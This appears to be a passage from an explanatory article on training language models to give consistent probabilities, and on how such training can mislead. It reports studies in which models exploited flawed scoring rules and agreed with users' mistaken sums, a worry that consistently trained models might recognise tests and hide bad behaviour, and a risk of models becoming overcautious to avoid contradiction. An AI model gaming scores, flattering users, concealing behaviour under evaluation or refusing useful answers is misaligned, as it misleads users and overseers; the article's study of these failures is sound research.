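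Andrews's evidence that training can help includes OpenForecaster, whose average arbitrage score improved although its negation score did not. Potash describes a proposal by the organisation LawZero that goes further than adding a penalty to an existing model. Its "Scientist AI" would be a predictor trained from the start with a penalty for inconsistent probabilities. In theory, the predictor could minimize its loss only by giving every statement the correct probability given the evidence, so a fully trained version would be both coherent and accurate.

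### Better answers or better test scores?

The main objection, which Paleka and colleagues also raised, is that a model can satisfy a consistency penalty without its beliefs becoming more accurate. Andrews accepts this and recommends the penalties only alongside other training signals. Pres and colleagues warn that models may avoid contradiction by becoming too cautious to be useful, and recommend training for helpfulness at the same time.

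A classifier trained to give consistent probabilities can fail to track the truth, even when it is penalized for answers near 50%. In *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) studied a method that looks for a model's knowledge by training a small classifier on its internal activations. The classifier is trained to give a statement and its negation probabilities that sum to one, with an extra penalty when both are near 0.5. They proved that a classifier can satisfy both conditions perfectly by tracking any yes-or-no feature of the questions. It outputs 1 for the statement and 0 for its negation when the feature is present, and the reverse when it is absent. In one experiment, they added the word "Banana" or "Shed" at random to prompts about film reviews. Many of the classifiers learned to detect which word was there instead of whether the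 review was positive.

An anchor avoids this by tying some answers to the truth, but it only works for questions with known answers. A developer training a forecaster could anchor it to questions that have already resolved. It is unknown whether the benefit would extend to questions about 2050, where a test that doesn't require outcomes would be most valuable.

Training for agreement can also strengthen an existing fault. In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, Africa and Mani (2026) trained models to misbehave and then applied seven methods that reward consistent answers. The models exploited flawed scoring rules less often in 63% of runs. But they agreed with users' mistaken sums less often in only 25% of runs, and more often in most of the others. Africa and Mani suggest that consistency training removes behaviour that varies from prompt to prompt and reinforces behaviour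 that is already stable. Paraphrase training could likewise reinforce a forecast that is wrong in every wording. However, their methods compared answers instead of probabilities, and the harm nearly disappeared in models that had already received ordinary training on human feedback.

A model may represent the right answer internally but fail to report it. *Represented but misread* (2026) examined two base models that called negated statements "False" almost every time, although a classifier could judge the statements almost perfectly from the models' activations. Fine-tuning corrected the answers, while the classifier's performance stayed the same. If a negation gap has this cause, training can make the answers more accurate without improving the model's underlying knowledge.

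Pres and colleagues also consider a safety objection to their proposal. A model trained to behave consistently everywhere might develop a stable representation of itself, which could help it recognize when it is being tested and hide bad behaviour. They reply that a model whose descriptions of itself match its actions should be easier to audit, but they still want separate tests for deception.

Training a model on consistency checks can make those checks less useful for finding its errors. After training, a large gap still means that something is wrong, but a small gap is weaker evidence of accuracy. In Dragonevskiy's first training experiment, all four runs had small negation gaps, including the two whose accuracy on chained comparisons was at chance.

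Developers could keep some coherence checks out of training, for example by training a model on negation and paraphrase pairs and testing it on conjunctions. But if they adopted Andrews's proposal and penalized every contradiction among a set of events, no coherence test on those answers could reveal an error. They would need to test the model on different kinds of events or wait for the outcomes.
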